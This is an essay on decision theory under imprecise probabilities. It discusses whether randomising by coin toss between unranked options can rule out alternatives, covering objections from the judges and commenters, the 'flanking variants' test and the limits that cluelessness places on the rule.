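Clifton, one of the competition's judges, doubts that someone who prefers neither result of a coin toss to a third option should have to prefer the toss to that option. The agent knows that, however the coin lands, they will then have no preference between going through with the plan and saving one person. This doubt is much like Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, on which a gamble can be better than another option only if one of its possible results is better than that option.

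Thornley admits that this implication is odd and points out a stranger one. Suppose the agent adopts a plan with a 97% chance of doing nothing and a 3% chance of tossing the coin between the two gambles. This plan saves 1.5 lives on average on every function, so it is better than saving one person for sure. Yet the agent will almost certainly end up doing nothing, which is worse than saving one person, and will otherwise get a gamble that they don't prefer to saving one person.

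One proposed repair is to add functions to the representor until the agent's present preferences match the ones they will have after the toss. These would have to include functions on which X is almost certainly false if the coin lands heads and almost certainly true if it lands tails. On those functions, tossing the coin would nearly always lead to the wrong gamble and would save less than one life on average, so it would no longer beat the sure rescue. Thornley replies that no amount of reflection would lead anyone to believe that an ordinary coin is linked to X in this way. A participant suggested treating the extra functions as a device for describing choices, not as beliefs. But it is then unclear why functions that nobody believes should determine how many people to rescue.

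Clifton's objection does show that a donor can lose a preference for the toss by learning its result. If an assistant tosses the coin and seals the result in an envelope, the donor would rather send the envelope than fund E, but that preference disappears if the donor looks inside. A donor who wants to keep the preference therefore has a reason to avoid free information, which is strange.

However, the donor can still carry out the plan without ever acting against a preference. If the coin selects A, the donor no longer prefers the plan to E, but has no reason to switch, because E isn't better than A. The danger is that switching to E will seem permissible whichever way the coin lands. A donor who would switch either way is certain to end up with E, which is half a point worse on each weighing than the toss would have been on average.

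When a gift can be divided, the donor can avoid this problem by splitting it. If half the money did half the good, giving half to A and half to B would score 8 and 7, the same as the toss, and no later result could change how the donor sees it. Thornley credits Michael St. Jules with the related point that a portfolio of projects can be better than doing nothing on every worldview even when no single project is. A coin is useful for hedging mainly when neither charity can use half the gift, as with A and B.

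### Finding the options that a coin rules out

A fair coin isn't always the right device. In an example from Troffaes, the outcome depends on a bent coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 2 |
| Safe | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 20% first, 80% second | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Neither of the first two options beats the safe one throughout that range, but a lottery that picks the first 20% of the time and the second 80% does, because it is worth 2.4 whichever way the bent coin lands. A fair toss between them is worth 1.5 if the bent coin lands heads and 3 if it lands tails, which averages only 1.95 if heads is 70% likely. Someone who tried only a fair toss would therefore wrongly conclude that randomising couldn't improve on the safe option. To beat the safe option throughout the range, the lottery has to pick the first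 option between about 12% and 23% of the time.

Real donors have far more options and no table of results. Thornley accepts that the mixture beating a given option may involve a huge number of actions, and that nobody could reliably identify it. A commenter argued that an option isn't wrong just because some unidentified mixture beats it, since people can't choose a plan they can't find. Thornley replied that it still seems wrong to choose B if you remember that a third option beats it but have forgotten what that option was. The commenter shared that intuition but was not sure it could be trusted.

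I think the reply works only if the person can act on it. Someone who knows that B isn't best on any function can choose an option that is best on at least one, without finding the mixture. If they can't identify such an option, learning that an unknown lottery would beat B doesn't help them much.

To show that real options of this kind exist, Thornley proposed the "flanking variants" test, which compares an action with slightly different versions of itself. For example, someone who could give $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation could also give $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to imagine any reflection that would show $5 to be better than both. Thornley concluded that the $5 gift was not best on any function, and therefore that some mixture was better.

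A commenter pointed out a flaw in the test. The $5 gift might never be better than both of its neighbours because a cent makes no difference, in which case all three could be equally good and jointly best. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. For example, saving exactly 50 people for sure is never the only best option, and on most functions one of the gambles does better, but no mixture beats it, because the fair toss also saves 50. The test should instead be whether reflection could lead you to judge that an action is at least joint best. Thornley thinks the $5 gift still fails this test, but admits that this is much harder to check.

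The test may also rule out too much. Every amount has neighbours, except for extremes such as giving away everything you own, and even then you could give a millisecond earlier or later. Thornley points out that with finitely many actions, at least one must be best on each function, so the test can't be right to exclude them all. But Clifton doubts that people can identify those actions when there are so many ways to act.

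### A thin recommendation

Even if a donor could find an option that is uniquely best on some function, that might not be much of a reason to choose it. In the judges' comments that Will Aldred published with the results, Clifton calls this a very thin form of support, because the same option may look terrible on another function. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.

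The worry is more vivid if we change Thornley's example so that each gamble would save 100 people if it succeeded but cause 90 other deaths if it failed. The toss now saves five lives on average whether X is true or false, so it still beats saving one person for sure. Thornley's rule forbids saving the one person and permits either gamble, although each is almost certain to cause 90 deaths on some probability functions. Many people would save the one person anyway, perhaps because they follow a norm against risking people's lives, which the rule leaves out, or because they don't trust an option that only one part of their evidence supports.

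Clifton thinks that an action that ordinary morality strongly favours should at least be permissible, even if it is not best on any function. Thornley agrees that it can be permissible all things considered, because the rule covers only impartial altruistic reasons and people should also take other moral views into account. That division is sensible, but it means the coin may rule out an option on altruistic grounds without making it wrong to choose.

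The rule also gives less guidance to people who are more clueless. If X is between 60% and 70% likely, only the gamble on X being true is ever best. If X is between 40% and 70% likely, each gamble is best on some probability functions, so the agent may choose either. For someone who is clueless enough, every action might be best on some function, and then a coin would rule out nothing. This seriously limits Thornley's reply to DiGiovanni, which is meant to help the most clueless people.

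The limit on a donor's choice is clearest when the scores are known and only the donor's altruistic reasons matter. Charities A, B and E are unranked with one another, but drawing one of the three names from a hat gives average scores of about 7.8 and 6.8, while a coin toss between A and B gives averages of 8 and 7. The donor should therefore leave E out of the hat, and shouldn't fund it directly either, even though neither A nor B is better than E.
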